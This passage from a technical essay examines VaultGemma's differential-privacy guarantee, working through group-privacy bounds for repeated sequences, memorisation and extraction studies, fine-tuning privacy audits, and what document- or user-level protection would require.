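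$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]+\delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Each further copy adds another ε and another term to the sum. For k copies, the result is the bound that *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) gives:

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\ \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\right)$$

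For five copies, epsilon is 10 and delta is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. A common but looser bound on delta, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ, gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The last column of the table applies the tighter bound to the phone number that would otherwise appear once in a million tries.

| Copies | Epsilon | Delta | Highest possible chance of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0055% |
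| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | No limit |

At 13 copies of a sequence, delta exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of any output. The guarantee weakens in the same way when different sequences are about the same person. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so even if the software sampled it only once, the guarantee for the whole document has an epsilon of about 20.

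This bound holds for any private algorithm, so it can be very loose for a particular one. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to calculate the exact group guarantee for DP-SGD, assuming that the attacker sees every step. Each of the k copies enters a batch independently, so the number of copies in a batch follows a binomial distribution. The gradient sum can shift by at most that number times the clipping limit. A privacy accountant then adds up the privacy losses over the steps.

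VaultGemma's dataset is so large that the chance of any batch in the whole run containing two of a given five copies is only about 1 in 600. The five copies therefore act almost like one sequence sampled five times as often. A rough calculation with Ganesh's method gives an epsilon of about 5 at the original delta, which would cap the phone number's probability at about 0.015% instead of 2.2%. So a handful of copies doesn't destroy the protection, although hundreds or thousands would.

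### Two tests of memorisation

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples from across its training data, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google counted a passage as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if the text was within an edit distance of 10%. All the non-private Gemma models showed some memorisation, but VaultGemma showed none. If the samples were independent, finding no memorisation in a million of them puts the true rate below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence.

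In their 2026 workshop paper *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose passages that a model was more likely to have memorised. They started with a published benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same text there, and its second half neither repeats itself nor appears in the first half. After they converted the text to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages were usable. The table shows the share that each model completed.

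| Model | Exact | Within 10% | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages exactly. When the required continuation was 75 tokens long instead of 50, its rate fell to 4.3%.

Both results can be true because they concern different text. Most passages in a sample of a huge collection occur only once or a few times, and the guarantee is strongest for these. The Pile passages recur, and the model can learn something from many copies that it could not learn from any one of them. Dreben also concludes in *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, a reply published in May 2026, that neither result contradicts the formal guarantee.

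The two results are consistent only if passages like those in the benchmark are rare in VaultGemma's training data. If the model completes 7.6% of such passages, 40 of them among Google's million samples should have produced about three completions. Google found none, so there were probably fewer than 40. That is possible but not obvious, because random sampling picks repeated text more often than unique text. Google's report doesn't give how often its test passages occurred, which would help settle the question.

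### How much does the 7.6% show?

Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's training data because Google hasn't published it. That data may contain a passage thousands of times or not at all, so five occurrences in the Pile can't be taken as the k in the group bound. If the rough epsilon of 5 for five copies is right, the passages that VaultGemma completed probably occurred far more than five times in its training data.

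The examples support this. VaultGemma completed the standard code that Apple's software puts into new iPhone apps, and a long checksum that web pages use when they load a popular script. Nobody could guess the checksum, so the model almost certainly saw it in training, but it appears on many web pages and reveals nothing about a particular person. Personal details repeated that often would be equally exposed, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many of them the model completes.

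A model can also complete text that did not appear in exactly that form in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining models from random weights.

1. They trained a model and found 50-token passages whose second half it could complete from the first.
2. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data.
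3. They trained a new model on what remained.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted text that shared shorter runs of words with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the 40% therefore came from near-copies and overlapping fragments, along with a few simple patterns such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the procedure with OLMo-2-1B, an open model of VaultGemma's size, and found that the model could complete many passages, especially software licences and other boilerplate.

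These experiments matter for VaultGemma because its guarantee limits only how much a single sequence can affect the model. If a model can complete a passage even when trained without any exact copy of it, removing one sequence would hardly matter. The model can therefore complete that passage without having learned much from any single record.

VaultGemma's rate was about 30% lower than those of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Diwan and colleagues attribute the difference to DP-SGD, but neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. Llama is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's recipe but is larger, and larger models generally memorise more, as Gemma 7B's higher rate suggests. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, which would lower its rate even on predictable passages. A fair test needs a second billion-parameter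 model trained on the same data with the same steps but without privacy noise.

The researchers also tried 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two completions matched public information about real people. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation, because they couldn't check the training data. They also didn't run the same prompts on a non-private model. Work email addresses often follow a predictable pattern, so a model can sometimes produce a real one by combining a common name with an organisation's web address.

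Dreben proposes that developers announce, before release, which tests they will accept as evidence about memorisation. That would stop either side from choosing a convenient test afterwards, though people would still have to agree on which passages matter. Dreben also lists details that Google left out, including the clipping limit and the sampling rate. The clipping limit doesn't affect epsilon, because the noise multiplier is relative to it, but the sampling rate does, and outsiders can only estimate it from the batch size and dataset size.

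An outside audit can't yet fill this gap. The established methods for measuring a lower limit on epsilon require the auditor to insert test records before training. An extraction test on the finished model can reveal leaks, but it can't show whether the true epsilon is 2.

### Fine-tuning brings in new, unprotected data

VaultGemma's guarantee covers only pretraining. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for computer-security teams, found that VaultGemma could still memorise test records planted in its fine-tuning data.

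Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often this happens. In November 2026, they still chose VaultGemma to represent private pretraining. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each appearing between 1 and 50 times, and trained low-rank adapters for three passes. An attacker then prompted the model with the text that came before each address or number.

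After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 6.3% of the details with 20 copies and 45.8% of those with 50. Gemma 3 1B revealed 7.7% and 61.7%, while Llama 3.2 1B revealed 94.7% of those with 20 copies. VaultGemma's lower rates don't necessarily mean that private pretraining makes later data safer, because it also learned less from the rest of the fine-tuning set. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 54% accuracy, compared with 75% for Gemma 3 1B.

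Clipping the gradients without adding noise left VaultGemma's rate at 50 copies almost unchanged. With full DP-SGD at epsilon 5, no attack succeeded on any of the four models tested, even for details with 50 copies. The group bound gives no protection at 50 copies, so here too it is more pessimistic than the measured leak. Noor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might still succeed.

VaultGemma's lack of leaks may partly reflect a failure to learn. After private fine-tuning, it was 32% accurate on the sentence test, about the same as guessing among the three answers, while Gemma 3 1B was 58% accurate. In sorting news stories into four topics, VaultGemma was 48% accurate and Gemma 3 1B was 75% accurate. The batches of 64 examples and the low learning rate were poor choices for DP-SGD, so better settings would probably help both models. Still, a developer who wants privacy in both pretraining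 and fine-tuning starts with a weaker model, which has more to learn during private fine-tuning.

### What protecting documents or people would take

To protect whole documents, Google would have to count all the sequences from a document, including repeated copies, as one record. For short documents, this might need little extra noise. By a rough calculation with Ganesh's method, raising the noise multiplier from 0.614 to about 0.8 would keep epsilon at 2 for seven sequences together, with the same batch size and number of steps. Long documents would need either more noise or a cap on how many of their sequences enter the training data.

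Packing would also have to change. If software joins documents end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens, removing one document shifts the boundaries of the sequences that follow it, so two datasets that differ in one document could differ in many sequences. Giving each document its own sequences avoids this, but short documents would need a lot of padding. Neither change would account for text copied across separate web pages, so Google would also have to remove duplicates or group them.

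Protecting all of a person's text is harder still, because ordinary web text often has no reliable record of who wrote it. Even with that record, this protection needs significantly more noise than protecting single examples, and the difficulty grows with the size of the model, as Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* explains.

A record of authors may not be enough, even for email, where every message has a sender. The Enron experiment in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* avoided received emails, forwarded messages and duplicated threads because text by several authors requires a more complicated guarantee. A web-scale dataset contains much of this text, from quoted forum posts to news articles about private individuals. User-level privacy would limit what a journalist's articles reveal about the journalist, but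 if several journalists report the same person's address, only a group guarantee still protects that person.
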